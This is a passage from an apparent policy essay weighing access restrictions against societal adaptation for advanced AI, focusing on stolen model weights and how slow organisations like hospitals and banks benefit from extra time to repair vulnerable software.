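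The two sides are closer on stolen weights than on released ones. Kapoor and Narayanan object most to measures that restrict people who have done nothing wrong or that bypass normal lawmaking, and a company that guards its own weights does neither. They also accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), likewise called adaptation a "crucial complement" to controls on what AI systems can do.

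Their argument is especially strong for theft, because a developer may not know that its weights have been stolen. A hospital that has already fixed its software is safer even if a foreign agency secretly copied the weights last year. But such repairs take a long time. Even OpenAI and Anthropic do not expect to finish replacing their own vulnerable ciphers before 2027. A few extra months of secrecy would help a slower hospital or bank a good deal if it used the time to make the repairs.
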